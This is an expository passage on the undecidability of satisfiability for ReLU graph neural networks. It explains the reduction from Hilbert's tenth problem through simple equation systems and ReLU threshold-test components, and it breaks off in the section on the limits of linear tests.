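# The undecidability of satisfiability for ReLU neural networks, by reduction from Hilbert's tenth problem

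## Graph neural networks and the satisfiability question

A graph neural network (GNN) is a machine-learning model whose input is a graph, a set of vertices with edges between some of them. A molecule, for example, is a graph with atoms as vertices and bonds as edges. The model assigns a list of numbers to each vertex, updates the lists layer by layer using numbers from other vertices, and takes its answer from the last layer. Schwarzentruber (2026), in *Lecture Notes on Verifying Graph Neural Networks*, mentions uses in drug discovery, recommendation in social networks and the separation of voices in music scores.

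Formal verification tries to prove that a system meets a specification on every possible input. For a GNN that answers yes or no, the most basic question of this kind is satisfiability, which asks whether any graph, of whatever size, makes the network answer yes. *Decidability of Graph Neural Networks via Logical Characterizations* (Benedikt, Lu and Tan, 2024) proves that no algorithm answers this question correctly for all GNNs built with ReLU, a very common component of neural networks. The proof turns a system of polynomial equations into a GNN that answers yes on some graph exactly when the equations have a whole-number solution. An algorithm for satisfiability could therefore tell whether any such system is solvable, but this is Hilbert's tenth problem, which is known to have no algorithmic solution.

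Satisfiability is decidable for ordinary neural networks, which take a fixed number of numerical inputs, although it is hard to solve in practice. The reason it is decidable for these networks also shows how undecidability arises on graphs.

### Feedforward networks

A feedforward network passes a fixed number of numerical inputs once through a fixed sequence of layers. Each layer turns a vector x into f(Ax + b), where A is a matrix of weights, b is a vector of biases and f is an activation function applied to every entry. Without the activation function, all the layers together would compute a single linear function. ReLU, short for "rectified linear unit", is the activation function that returns its input when the input is positive and 0 otherwise, so its graph consists of two straight pieces that meet at 0.

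Bollig (2026), in *Verification of Neural Networks*, gives an example small enough to check by hand. It has two inputs, three ReLUs and the output

> y = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(x₂) − ReLU(−x₂).

The last two terms always add up to x₂, so y is x₁ when x₁ is larger and x₂ otherwise, which is the maximum of the two inputs. For example, on the inputs 3 and 5, the three ReLUs give 0, 5 and 0, so y is 5. Trained weights are rarely this easy to interpret. Bollig compares this network with another of the same shape, with weights such as 0.33 and 1.13, which returns 3.049 on the inputs 3 and 2, and remarks that it is less clear what the second network computes.

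The satisfiability question for a feedforward network is whether some input meets one set of linear conditions while its output meets another. Much of the literature calls this the reachability problem. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) studied it for 45 prototype networks from a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Each network has 300 ReLUs, takes in distances, angles and speeds, and scores five possible advisories. The system chooses the advisory with the lowest score. One requirement was that "clear of conflict" must not have the lowest score when another aircraft is directly ahead and approaching. The input conditions for checking this are a distance between 1,500 and 1,800 feet, a bearing within 0.06 radians of straight ahead, and suitable limits on heading and speed. The output conditions are that the score for "clear of conflict" is no higher than any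 of the other four. An input that meets both sets is an encounter in which the network may give dangerous advice. If there is no such input, the requirement holds for all of the infinitely many encounters in that range.

A computer can settle this question about infinitely many inputs because each ReLU has only two modes. It is either on, when its argument is at least 0 and it outputs that argument, or off, when its argument is at most 0 and it outputs 0. (Both modes give the same output at exactly 0.) Once every ReLU is fixed as on or off, every number in the network is a linear function of the inputs. This leaves a system of linear equations and inequalities, called a linear program, which algorithms can solve in polynomial time, meaning in a number of steps that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's length.

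One satisfiability question for the maximum network is whether y can be at most 1 while x₁ is at least 2. If the three ReLUs are on, on and off, then x₁ ≥ x₂ ≥ 0 and y = (x₁ − x₂) + x₂ = x₁, so x₁ would have to be both at least 2 and at most 1. If they are off, on and off, then y = x₂ ≥ x₁ ≥ 2, which contradicts y ≤ 1. The other six patterns also fail, so no pair of real numbers satisfies the constraints. In general, n ReLUs have 2ⁿ on/off patterns, and each can be checked in finite time, so the question is decidable.

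A finite search can still be infeasible. A collision-avoidance network with 300 ReLUs has about 2 × 10⁹⁰ activation patterns. The algorithm of Katz and colleagues avoids most of them by letting a candidate solution temporarily violate some ReLUs, repairing it step by step, and splitting a ReLU into its two cases only when the repairs fail. But the problem is NP-complete, and no one has found an algorithm that solves any NP-complete problem in polynomial time in the worst case. A problem is in NP when every yes-instance has a certificate that a computer can check in polynomial time, and it is NP-complete when, in addition, every other problem in NP can be translated into it in polynomial time.

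Katz and colleagues stated in 2017 that the problem is NP-complete. This is correct, but their proof had gaps in both the membership and hardness halves, which Sälzer and Lange (2022) found and closed in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*. To show membership in NP, Katz and colleagues guessed a satisfying input and checked it by running the network, but they gave no bound on the length of the real numbers in that input when written out. Sälzer and Lange instead guess whether each ReLU is on or off, using one bit per ReLU, and solve the resulting linear program. This supplies the missing bound, because a linear program with rational coefficients that has an optimal solution has one of polynomial length. Wurm (2026), in *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems*, treats this style of argument as a special case of a theorem about real addition that Sontag proved in 1985.

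The other half, hardness, is worth following because it shows how a network can encode a problem that has nothing to do with networks. The starting point is 3SAT. An instance is a list of clauses, each of the form "p or q or r", where p, q and r are variables or negated variables, and the question is whether some choice of true and false for the variables makes every clause true. Let each variable be an input of the network, with 1 for true and 0 for false. Negation is 1 − x. A clause becomes

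> 1 − ReLU(1 − p − q − r),

which is 0 when all three entries are 0 and exactly 1 as soon as at least one of them is 1. Add up the clauses and require the total to equal their number. This works as long as the inputs are 0 or 1, but a feedforward network accepts any real numbers, and a linear condition cannot pick out two isolated points from a line. Katz and colleagues therefore added a piece of network that was supposed to keep each input within a small distance ε of 0 or 1. Sälzer and Lange point out that it also lets the value 2ε through, along with everything else between 0 and 1. They replace it by

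> ReLU(1/2 − x) + ReLU(x − 1/2) − 1/2,

which is 0 when x is 0 or 1 and at no other point, and require this output to be 0.

Sälzer and Lange show that the problem stays NP-hard even for networks with a single hidden layer and one output, and *Iterated Narrow Networks* (2026) proves it NP-complete for deep networks of width four. Sälzer and Lange also give a polynomial-time algorithm for networks with at most a constant number of ReLUs. The difficulty comes from the number of ReLUs, which a feedforward network's description specifies.

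### How a graph neural network computes

A feedforward network can take a graph as an adjacency matrix, a square table with a 1 wherever an edge runs from one vertex to another. Schwarzentruber points out two problems with this approach. A network built for matrices of one size cannot take a larger graph, and listing the same vertices in a different order changes the matrix and may change the output. A GNN avoids both problems by doing the same calculation at every vertex.

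Benedikt and colleagues define a graph as a finite, non-empty set of vertices with directed edges, which may run from a vertex to itself. An undirected edge is a pair of directed edges, one each way. The out-neighbours of a vertex v are the vertices that edges from v lead to, and its in-neighbours are the vertices with edges leading to v. Every vertex also has colours, which are yes/no labels. In a molecule, for example, "carbon" might be one colour and "electrically charged" another, and a vertex may have both or neither. The network receives each colour as a 1 or a 0, and these numbers are the vertex's first features. A feature is one of the numbers that a vertex carries at a given layer.

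Write old(v) for the list of features at v before a layer and new(v) for the list after it. Then

> new(v) = f( C · old(v) + A · [sum of old(u) over the out-neighbours u of v] + B · [sum of old(u) over the in-neighbours u of v] + R · [sum of old(u) over all vertices u] + b ).

Here C, A, B and R are matrices of rational numbers, b is a list of rational biases, and f is the activation function. Each layer has its own matrices and biases, and the number of features may change from layer to layer. The formula does not depend on the number of vertices in the graph or on their order.

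The two neighbour sums are called local aggregation, and the sum over all vertices is called the global readout. A network is local when R is zero in every layer, so that a vertex receives numbers only from its neighbours. It is outgoing-only when B is zero in every layer, so that neighbour sums run only along edges that leave the vertex. An outgoing-only network may still have a readout. The network accepts a vertex if the vertex's first feature in the last layer is at least 1/2, which is an arbitrary threshold.

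Schwarzentruber works through an example graph with three vertices u, v and w and one colour, which v and w have and u lacks. Edges run from u to v and w, from v to w, and from w back to u. The first layer multiplies each vertex's feature by −3, adds twice the sum of its out-neighbours' features and applies ReLU.

| Vertex | Own feature | Sum over out-neighbours | −3 · own + 2 · sum | After ReLU |
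|---|---|---|---|---|
| u | 0 | 1 + 1 = 2 | 4 | 4 |
| v | 1 | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| w | 1 | 0 | −3 | 0 |

A network with only the first layer would accept u and reject v and w. Schwarzentruber's second layer adds each vertex's own feature to the sum of its out-neighbours' features. u stays at 4, v stays at 0, and w, whose only out-neighbour is u, rises from 0 to 4, so the two-layer network accepts u and w. Local aggregation moves information one edge per layer, so after two layers w's feature depends on the colours two steps away.

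A readout has no such delay. Suppose the first layer also adds the sum over all vertices, with weight 1. That sum is 0 + 1 + 1 = 2 for every vertex, so the three values before ReLU become 6, 1 and −1. The layer returns 6, 1 and 0, and vertex v, whose feature was 0 before, now has a positive feature.

The value at u, here 4, can also grow without bound. If u had a thousand coloured out-neighbours, the same layer would give it 2,000. A single feature can hold a count of any size with ReLU, but not with truncated ReLU, which caps values at 1.

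### Satisfiability, and what it means for no algorithm to exist

A GNN is satisfiable if it accepts at least one vertex of at least one finite graph. A stricter variant requires a graph in which it accepts every vertex. Schwarzentruber lists satisfiability first among verification tasks for GNNs, and many safety questions of the form "can this network ever give output X?" reduce to it.

Suppose a GNN gives every account in a social network a score s, and accounts with a score of 10 or more are promoted to other users. One colour marks accounts that have been fraudulent, with c = 1 for those and c = 0 for the rest. We can express whether a fraudulent account can be promoted as a satisfiability question. Let the network carry c unchanged through all its layers, and add two layers at the end. The first computes ReLU(s − 9.5) and ReLU(s − 10). Their difference t is 0 for scores up to 9.5, rises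 to 1/2 at a score of 10 and stays there. The second computes ReLU(t + c − 1), which is 1/2 when c = 1 and s is at least 10, and less than 1/2 in every other case. The enlarged network is satisfiable exactly when a fraudulent account can reach a score of 10 on some graph. A proof that it is unsatisfiable would guarantee that this cannot happen in a social network of any size or shape.

Satisfiability is closely related to equivalence. Two GNNs are equivalent if they accept the same vertices in all graphs, which an engineer would want to check before replacing a large network with a smaller one. A network is unsatisfiable exactly when it is equivalent to a network whose output is always 0, so a method for checking equivalence would also decide satisfiability. Benedikt and colleagues note that their results on satisfiability, both positive and negative, carry over to equivalence.

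An algorithm for a yes/no problem is a finite set of instructions that a computer can follow and that always halts with the right answer, whatever the instance. A problem is undecidable if it has no algorithm. If satisfiability is undecidable for a class of networks, someone may still find out whether a particular network is satisfiable, but no single procedure gets every network right. The usual way to prove undecidability is a reduction, a computable translation of instances of one problem into instances of another that preserves the yes/no answer. If problem P reduces to problem Q, then an algorithm for Q would give one for P, since one could translate each instance of P and run the algorithm for Q on the result. So if P is undecidable, Q must be too. To show that GNN satisfiability is undecidable, one therefore has to start from a problem already known to be undecidable and translate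 it into networks. The translation of 3SAT into feedforward networks is also a reduction, with the extra requirement that it run in polynomial time.

A reduction can also prove that a problem is decidable, if the target problem has an algorithm. Bollig translates statements about feedforward ReLU networks into linear real arithmetic, the logic of linear inequalities between real numbers with "and", "or", "not" and quantifiers. Each ReLU becomes a short formula with two cases, on and off. Linear real arithmetic is decidable, so any question about these networks that can be translated this way is decidable too, including satisfiability, robustness to small changes of the input, and the equivalence of two networks.

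This translation needs a list of the ReLUs, and for a GNN the list depends on the graph. When the vertices are known, one can write out the calculation at each vertex and treat the whole as one large feedforward network. *Reachability-Based Formal Verification of Graph Neural Networks with Node and Edge Features* (2026) counts 160 ReLUs per vertex for one three-layer design, which gives a large but finite total of 18,880 on a test model of a power grid with 118 vertices. When the only inputs are edges and colours, one can try every graph instead of solving linear programs. A graph with n vertices has n² possible directed edges, including self-loops, so with one colour there are 2^(n² + n) graphs to try, or 4,096 for three vertices.

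One can search for a satisfying graph by testing all graphs with one vertex, then all graphs with two, and so on. If the network is satisfiable, the search will find such a graph. If it is not, the search never ends, because failure at every size so far does not rule out success at a larger one. To decide satisfiability this way, one would need to compute, from the network's weights, a size at which the search can safely stop. Feedforward networks need no such bound because they have a fixed number of inputs and ReLUs. The theorem of Benedikt and colleagues implies that no algorithm can compute one for ReLU graph neural networks with a global readout, or for local ones that sum over both kinds of neighbour.

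## Hilbert's tenth problem and the reduction to simple equations

Benedikt and colleagues translate Hilbert's tenth problem into networks. The problem suits graphs because a graph has a whole number of vertices of each colour, so a graph with x vertices of one colour and y of another can stand for a candidate solution of an equation in x and y. They translate a version that uses systems of equations, each with at most one addition or one multiplication.

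### The problem of 1900 and the halting problem

In 1900 David Hilbert proposed 23 problems to the International Congress of Mathematicians in Paris. The tenth asked for a single process that determines "in a finite number of operations" whether any given Diophantine equation has an integer solution. A Diophantine equation has the form P(x₁, …, xₙ) = 0, where P is a polynomial with integer coefficients. For example, x² = 2y² + 1 has the solution x = 3, y = 2, while x² = 2y² has no solution except x = y = 0, because the square root of 2 is irrational. In *Hilbert's tenth problem for finitely generated rings*, Koymans and Pagano (2026) describe Hilbert's optimism as part of a general hope of mechanising mathematics.

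A simple search through all combinations of integers does half of what such a process must do. Like the search for a satisfying graph, it finds a solution if there is one and never ends if there is none.

Proving that no process can do better requires an exact definition of "process", which Alan Turing supplied in 1937. He also proved that no algorithm solves the halting problem, which asks whether a given program ever halts on a given input. Suppose that all programs are numbered 0, 1, 2 and so on, and that a program H could determine, for every a, whether program a halts on input a. Then one could write a program D that runs H on its input a, loops forever if program a halts on a, and halts if it does not. If d is the number of D, then D halts on input d exactly when it does not halt on input d. This is impossible, so H cannot exist.

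Let K be the set of numbers a for which program a halts on input a. No program can decide membership in K, but a program can list its elements. It runs program 0 on input 0, program 1 on input 1, and so on in parallel, one step at a time, and prints a whenever program a halts.

Equations can describe sets of numbers too. In

> a = (x + 2)(y + 2),

let a be a parameter, a number fixed in advance, and let the unknowns x and y range over the natural numbers 0, 1, 2, …. The equation is solvable for a = 15, with x = 1 and y = 3, but not for a = 7. In general it is solvable exactly when a is composite. A set is Diophantine if some polynomial equation with a parameter is solvable for the members of the set and for no other numbers.

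A program can list any Diophantine set by searching for solutions. The converse is a deep theorem, which Martin Davis, Hilary Putnam and Julia Robinson prepared and Yuri Matiyasevich completed in 1970: every set that a program can list is Diophantine. For the set K, the theorem supplies a polynomial G such that

> G(a, x₁, …, xₙ) = 0

is solvable exactly when program a halts on the input a. An algorithm for Hilbert's tenth problem would therefore decide membership in K, so there is no such algorithm.

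### Why the proof needed exponential growth

The difficulty was to describe a computation of any length with a fixed number of unknowns. A halting run is a finite list of machine states whose length varies between programs, but G has the same unknowns for every a. One way around this is to store a list z₀, z₁, z₂, … as the digits of a single number z₀ + z₁B + z₂B² + … in some base B. Reading the digit in position k then requires the power Bᵏ with k unknown, but the exponents in a polynomial are fixed.

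In 1961 Davis, Putnam and Robinson proved that every listable set has an equation of a more general kind, in which unknowns may also appear as exponents. Robinson had already shown that the exponents could be removed if there were a single Diophantine equation linking two unknowns so that one grows roughly exponentially with the other. Many mathematicians doubted that such an equation existed. *Diophantine Equations over ℤ* (Bayer, David and colleagues, 2025) quotes Kreisel's review of the 1961 paper, in which he found it "not altogether plausible" that all Diophantine problems reduce to a fixed number of variables and a fixed degree.

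Matiyasevich found the missing equation by using the Fibonacci numbers. Later versions of the proof use the Pell equation x² − (a² − 1)y² = 1, where a is a whole number greater than 1. For a = 2 this is x² − 3y² = 1, and the values of y that solve it are

> 0, 1, 4, 15, 56, 209, 780, 2,911, 10,864, …

Each value after the first few is about 3.7 times the one before, so the sequence grows exponentially. According to Koymans and Pagano, the key to the proof is that if yₘ² divides yₙ, then yₘ divides n, where yₙ is the value in position n, counting from 0. For example, y₂ is 4, and the first positive value divisible by 4² = 16 is y₈ = 10,864, whose position, 8, is divisible by 4. A polynomial equation can express that one value divides another, so through this property it can also give information about the position n, which acts as an exponent.

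### One equation with one parameter

The polynomial G is the same for all programs and only the number a changes, so undecidability already holds for a single family of equations. If a encodes both a program and its input, the equation is universal, meaning that it is solvable exactly when that program halts on that input. The version in *An undecidable problem in dynamics* (2026) has one parameter and nine unknowns in the natural numbers.

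Matiyasevich announced a bound of nine unknowns in 1975, and James Jones published the details in 1982. Nine remained the best bound until September 2026, when *On Hilbert's tenth problem over the integers with few unknowns* (Sun, 2026) lowered it to eight. The same paper lowers the bound from eleven to nine for unknowns that range over all integers.

Equations with so few unknowns have enormous degrees. Sun's bound on the degree for eight natural-number unknowns is about 3.6 × 10³⁷. With more unknowns, the degree can be as low as 4. Jones gave a universal equation of degree 4 with 58 unknowns, and Sun reduced the number of unknowns to 47. Low-degree equations are the more practical starting point for a translation into networks. According to *On Variable-Bounded Non-Linear Expansions of Presburger Arithmetic* (2026), Jones's equation can be written with at most 100 arithmetic operations.

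Some restricted classes of equations have algorithms. If an equation has a single unknown, any non-zero integer solution must divide the last non-zero coefficient, which leaves finitely many candidates. Bayer and colleagues note that equations of degree 2 are also decidable with any number of unknowns. The equation x² = 2y² + 1 belongs to this class, but the method that breaks it into simple equations works the same way for a universal equation.

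Several groups have checked the theorem with proof assistants, programs that verify every inference in a formal proof. *Hilbert's Tenth Problem in Coq (Extended Version)* (2020) presents the first full verification of both the 1970 theorem and the undecidability of the tenth problem, using Coq, now named Rocq. That proof passes through a problem closely related to the one Benedikt and colleagues translate. The task is to decide whether any natural numbers satisfy every constraint in a list of elementary constraints. Bayer and colleagues used another proof assistant, Isabelle, while still working out their bounds on unknowns and degree. The numbers in the first version of their paper were wrong, and they became confident of the correct ones only through the formal proof. Related mathematics has also been formalized in Lean and Mizar.

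### Integers, natural numbers and real numbers

Hilbert asked about integer solutions, but the translation into networks needs natural numbers because a graph cannot have a negative number of vertices. The two versions of the problem are equally hard. Every integer is a difference of two natural numbers, so one can replace each integer unknown x with a − b, where a and b are natural numbers. An algorithm that decides whether an equation has a natural-number solution would then also decide whether the original equation has an integer solution.

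The other direction uses Lagrange's theorem that every natural number is a sum of four integer squares, for example 7 = 2² + 1² + 1² + 1². Replacing each natural-number unknown by such a sum turns a question about natural numbers into one about integers. Bayer and colleagues point out that three new unknowns are enough for each one replaced, because every natural number also has the form a² + b² + c² + c with integers a, b and c, for example 7 = 1² + 0² + 2² + 2.

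Over the real numbers, the problem is decidable. Alfred Tarski found a method that can determine whether a given system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a real solution. The method removes one unknown at a time. For example, some real x satisfies x² + bx + c = 0 exactly when b² ≥ 4c, which does not contain x. When all the unknowns have been removed, only comparisons between known numbers remain.

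Tarski's method also shows that any polynomial condition on one real number, even with the help of further real unknowns, picks out a finite collection of points and intervals. Such a condition can pick out 0 and 1, as the translation of 3SAT into feedforward networks does, but it cannot pick out exactly the whole numbers. So even if a feedforward ReLU network could multiply its inputs, its satisfiability over the real numbers would still be decidable. A GNN differs because its input graph can have any whole number of vertices.

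For rational numbers, the question remained open until September 2026, when OpenAI proved that no algorithm exists for them either. Sun (2026), in *48 unknowns for Hilbert's tenth problem over the rationals*, showed that the problem is undecidable even with 48 unknowns. Soon afterwards, Conant and colleagues found an equation with 221 rational unknowns that forces a rational number to be an integer, and Sun (2026), in *ℤ is diophantine over ℚ with 26 unknowns*, reduced the number of unknowns to 26.

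### Breaking an equation into simple ones

A simple equation system is a finite set of equations, each in one of the forms

> x = 1,  x = y + z,  x = y · z,

to be solved in the natural numbers, including 0. Benedikt and colleagues require the variables within each equation to be different from one another. This rules out x = y + y and x = y · y, although any polynomial with a square in it seems to need the latter.

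We can get around the restriction by copying variables, which requires a variable equal to 0. The equations u = 1, w = 1 and u = w + z force z to be 0. For any variable x, the equation x′ = x + z then makes x′ a copy of x, so we can write x² as x · x′ and 2x as x + x′.

Subtraction can give an intermediate result that is not a natural number, such as 3 − 5. Moving every negative term across the equals sign first avoids this. For instance, x² − 2y² − 1 = 0 becomes x² = 2y² + 1. Both sides then have only positive coefficients, so every intermediate result is a natural number whenever the unknowns are.

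Next, one calculates each side a step at a time, introducing a new variable for the result of each addition or multiplication. One builds coefficients from 1 by doubling and adding. To make 5, one adds u and w to get 2, adds 2 to a copy of itself to get 4, and then adds u. Each binary digit after the first takes at most three equations: one to copy the number built so far, one to double it and, if the digit is 1, one to add 1. So even a universal equation with a very large parameter gives a system of manageable length, and only the equations that build the parameter differ from one program to another. Finally, if L and R are the variables for the two sides, the equation L = R + z makes them equal. One can often omit this equation by using L as the result of the last addition on the other side.

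The resulting system has a solution exactly when the polynomial equation does. A solution of the equation fixes the value of every new variable, which gives a solution of the system. Conversely, the values of the original unknowns in any solution of the system solve the equation. Since a computer can carry out the conversion, it is a reduction, and the solvability of simple equation systems is undecidable. *Global asymptotic stability of homogeneous polynomial vector fields is undecidable* (2026) uses the same kind of step-by-step decomposition in a proof about differential equations. The idea dates to the 1920s, when Thoralf Skolem used it to show that every Diophantine equation is equivalent to one of degree at most 4. He broke an equation into equations of degree at most 2, moved all terms of each to one side, and set the sum of the squares of the resulting expressions equal to 0.

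### The example x² = 2y² + 1

The equation x² = 2y² + 1 has the trivial solution x = 1, y = 0. To exclude it, we also require y to be at least 1. In natural numbers this means that y = s + 1 for some s, which is another simple equation. The whole system has 12 variables and 11 equations:

| Equation | Purpose | Values for x = 3, y = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| u = 1 | makes a 1 | u = 1 |
| w = 1 | makes another 1 | w = 1 |
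| u = w + z | makes z zero | 1 = 1 + 0 |
| x′ = x + z | copies x | 3 = 3 + 0 |
| p = x · x′ | makes p equal to x² | 9 = 3 · 3 |
| y′ = y + z | copies y | 2 = 2 + 0 |
| q = y · y′ | makes q equal to y² | 4 = 2 · 2 |
| q′ = q + z | copies q | 4 = 4 + 0 |
| r = q + q′ | makes r equal to 2y² | 8 = 4 + 4 |
| p = r + u | requires x² = 2y² + 1 | 9 = 8 + 1 |
| y = s + w | requires y ≥ 1 | 2 = 1 + 1 |

The values of x and y determine all the other variables. The next solution is x = 17, y = 12, which gives p = 289, q = 144, r = 288 and s = 11. The pair x = 1, y = 0 satisfies the first ten equations but fails the last, which would require 0 = s + 1.

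The system becomes unsolvable if we delete the variable r and replace the two equations that contain it by p = q + q′. It then expresses x² = 2y² with y at least 1, which has no solution because the square root of 2 is irrational. The network built from this system therefore accepts no vertex of any graph, but a search through all graphs would run forever without establishing this. For a universal equation, no algorithm can produce a proof of unsolvability in every case where there is no solution.

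### Why multiplication is the hard form

The equations x = 1 and x = y + z are linear. A system that contains only these two forms is a set of linear equations in natural numbers, and algorithms can decide whether it has a solution. Undecidability therefore depends on equations of the form x = y · z. Even the ability to square numbers would be enough, because

> 2yz = (y + z)² − y² − z²,

so squares and linear equations together can express any product. *On Variable-Bounded Non-Linear Expansions of Presburger Arithmetic* starts from Presburger arithmetic, the decidable logic of addition and order on whole numbers, and shows that it becomes undecidable with the addition of a test for perfect squares.

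A layer of a ReLU network can multiply features by fixed weights, but not by each other. A network can still check whether x = y + z, but no feedforward ReLU network with inputs x, y and z can accept exactly the triples of natural numbers with x = y · z.

Suppose a ReLU network accepted a triple of whole numbers exactly when the first is the product of the other two. It would then accept (n², n, n) for every odd number n. There are infinitely many of these triples but only finitely many patterns of ReLUs that are on or off, so two of the triples must have the same pattern. Within one pattern, acceptance amounts to a set of linear inequalities, and linear inequalities that hold at two points also hold halfway between them. If the two triples were (1, 1, 1) and (9, 3, 3), for example, the network would also accept (5, 2, 2), even though 2 × 2 is 4. The same happens with any two different odd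 numbers n and m, because the halfway point consists of whole numbers and its first entry exceeds the product of the other two by ((n − m)/2)².

Adding layers or ReLUs increases the number of patterns, but that number stays finite. To check products of every size, a GNN has to use the graph itself, where the number of terms in a sum can grow with the numbers being multiplied.

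## How ReLU layers test linear equations exactly

Suppose that the features at every vertex of a graph are values for all the variables of a simple equation system. To accept only solutions, a network must compare these values and turn the result into a yes or no. Benedikt and colleagues build a component that does this in a fixed number of layers. It reads n features at a vertex and returns them with one more feature, which is 1 if the original n meet a given condition and 0 otherwise.

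The conditions are Presburger formulas, which combine linear inequalities between whole numbers using "not", "and" and "or". One example is "x ≥ y + z and not 2y ≥ 7". The formulas never multiply one variable by another.

The extra feature has to be exactly 1 or 0, because later layers add it up over many vertices. With a thousand vertices, an error of 0.001 at each could make the total wrong by 1.

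### The threshold test

The basic condition is a·x ≥ c. Here a·x stands for a₁x₁ + … + aₙxₙ, the xᵢ are features, and the aᵢ and c are fixed integers. Two layers test it by computing

> ReLU(1 − ReLU(c − a·x)).

The inner ReLU gives the shortfall, the amount by which a·x falls short of c, or 0 if it does not fall short. The outer ReLU turns a shortfall of 0 into 1 and a shortfall of 1 or more into 0. For the condition 2x + 3y ≥ 12, the results are:

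| x | y | 2x + 3y | Shortfall | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2 | 16 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 | 12 | 0 | 1 |
| 4 | 1 | 11 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 12 | 0 |
| 2.75 | 2 | 11.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The test is correct in the first four rows but fails in the last, where x is not an integer. The condition is false there, but the test returns 0.5, which would be enough for a network to accept the vertex.

No choice of weights avoids such intermediate results, because the output of a ReLU network changes continuously with its inputs and so cannot jump from 0 to 1. The test instead puts the whole rise between c − 1 and c, where a·x never lies if it is a whole number. A related formula elsewhere in Benedikt and colleagues' paper has c − 1 in place of c, apparently by mistake. That version would return 1 for the third row of the table, where 2x + 3y is only 11.

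The same function has another form, which Krishnan and Mossel (2026), in *Depth Lower Bounds for ReLU Networks with Binary Inputs*, use to imitate the threshold gates of circuit theory. With z = a·x − c, it is

> ReLU(z + 1) − ReLU(z).

A whole number z is either at least 0, which gives 1, or at most −1, which gives 0. This form does not save a layer in a GNN, because the subtraction must be done in the next layer. *Primitive Recursion without Composition* (2026) also replaces threshold tests with a gate made of two ReLUs, to run whole-number computations on a recurrent network, which applies the same layers repeatedly. The paper stresses that the replacement is exact on the whole numbers that occur in the computation, but that the two functions differ on the real numbers in general.

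### Why the numbers stay whole

The input features are 0 or 1, and the networks that Benedikt and colleagues build from equations have only integer weights and biases. Each layer adds integer multiples of integers and applies ReLU, so every feature in every layer is a natural number, however large the graph. This depends on each layer summing the features of a vertex's neighbours. If it averaged them instead, a vertex with one coloured and one uncoloured neighbour would get the value 1/2. It also depends on exact arithmetic, whereas real hardware rounds very large sums.

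Fractional weights alone would not break the test. Schwarzentruber points out that in networks with truncated ReLU, if M is a common denominator of all the weights, every feature after t layers is a multiple of 1/Mᵗ. The same holds for ReLU. A nonzero shortfall is therefore at least some known fraction, and one can multiply it by a large enough integer before applying the outer ReLU.

If the weights are irrational, there may be no smallest shortfall. Benedikt and colleagues give the example √2·t₁ − t₂, where t₁ and t₂ are natural numbers. This expression takes infinitely many values between 0 and 1, some arbitrarily close to 0. For instance, 5√2 − 7 is about 0.07, 29√2 − 41 is about 0.01, and 169√2 − 239 is about 0.002.

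Feedforward networks have the same difficulty with their inputs, which can be any real numbers. Sälzer and Lange force inputs to be 0 or 1 with a condition that extends to any finite list of whole numbers, but not to all whole numbers. A GNN can obtain whole numbers of any size by counting vertices.

### "Not", "and", "or" and equality

Later layers can combine features that encode conditions as 1 or 0. Let p and p₁, …, pₖ be such features.

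| Condition | Formula |
|---|---|
| not p | ReLU(1 − p) |
| p₁ and … and pₖ | ReLU(1 − ReLU(k − p₁ − … − pₖ)) |
| p₁ or … or pₖ | ReLU(1 − ReLU(1 − p₁ − … − pₖ)) |

"And" and "or" are also threshold tests. "And" tests whether the sum of the truth values is at least k, and "or" tests whether it is at least 1. The sum itself can't be the output of "or", because it is 2 when two conditions hold.

Bates (2026), in *A PyTorch Library of Turing-Complete Neural Networks*, uses gates of this kind in software that converts a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, into the weights of a network without training. His formulas for "not" and two-condition "or" are the same as those above. His "and" needs only one layer, ReLU(p₁ + … + pₖ − (k − 1)), which is 1 if all k conditions hold and 0 otherwise. The two-layer version is slower, but it makes "and" and "or" take equally long.

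Other comparisons can be rewritten using "at least". The condition a·x ≤ c is the same as −a·x ≥ −c, and for whole numbers a·x > c is the same as a·x ≥ c + 1. The equation a·x = c holds exactly when a·x ≥ c and a·x ≤ c both hold.

### Two layers for each level of the formula

Benedikt and colleagues show that a formula of depth d takes 2d layers. A single inequality has depth 1. Putting "not" in front of a formula adds 1 to its depth, and joining formulas by "and" or "or" gives a depth one greater than the deepest part's. The component computes each part of depth h in layers 2h − 1 and 2h, once the results for all smaller parts are ready.

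For example, the condition "x ≥ 3 and not y ≥ 2" has depth 3. Layers 1 and 2 test x ≥ 3 and y ≥ 2 side by side. Layer 3 only copies the two results. Layer 4 negates the second result and copies the first again, and layers 5 and 6 compute the "and".

Copying a feature takes one ReLU. The new feature gets weight 1 from the old one and weight 0 from everything else, and ReLU leaves the value unchanged because it is never negative. The component carries the original values x and y through all six layers this way, so that later parts of the network can still use them. Copying a value v that may be negative takes two ReLUs, since v = ReLU(v) − ReLU(−v). Sälzer and Lange use this identity to build their feedforward networks from ReLUs alone.

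### Testing x = y + z

The equation x = y + z is the "and" of x ≥ y + z and x ≤ y + z. It has depth 2 and takes four layers. The triple (9, 8, 1) satisfies it and comes from the solution 3² = 2 · 2² + 1 of the example equation x² = 2y² + 1. The triple (49, 50, 1) does not satisfy it and comes from a near miss, since 7² is 49 and 2 · 5² + 1 is 51.

| Layer | New feature | For 9, 8, 1 | For 49, 50, 1 |
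|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | s = ReLU(y + z − x) | 0 | 2 |
| 1 | t = ReLU(x − y − z) | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | p = ReLU(1 − s), for "x ≥ y + z" | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | q = ReLU(1 − t), for "x ≤ y + z" | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | r = ReLU(2 − p − q) | 0 | 1 |
| 4 | ReLU(1 − r), for "x = y + z" | 1 | 0 |

Benedikt and colleagues use a shortcut for a single equation in a small example. At most one of s and t is positive, and both are 0 exactly when the equation holds, so ReLU(1 − s − t) gives the answer after two layers. The result is 1 for the first triple and ReLU(−1) = 0 for the second.

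The general method can test any number of equations at once. The system for x² = 2y² + 1 with y ≥ 1 has 12 variables and nine linear equations, which amount to 18 inequalities. One "and" can join all the inequalities, so the formula still has depth 2 and takes four layers, however large the system is. The number of features grows with the system, because each variable, each inequality and the final "and" has its own feature. This system needs 31 features at every vertex.

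### What linear tests cannot do

The component uses no sums over neighbours and no global readout, so the output at a vertex of a network built only from such components would depend only on that vertex's own colours. With n colours there are 2ⁿ possible combinations, and one could decide satisfiability by testing a one-vertex graph for each.

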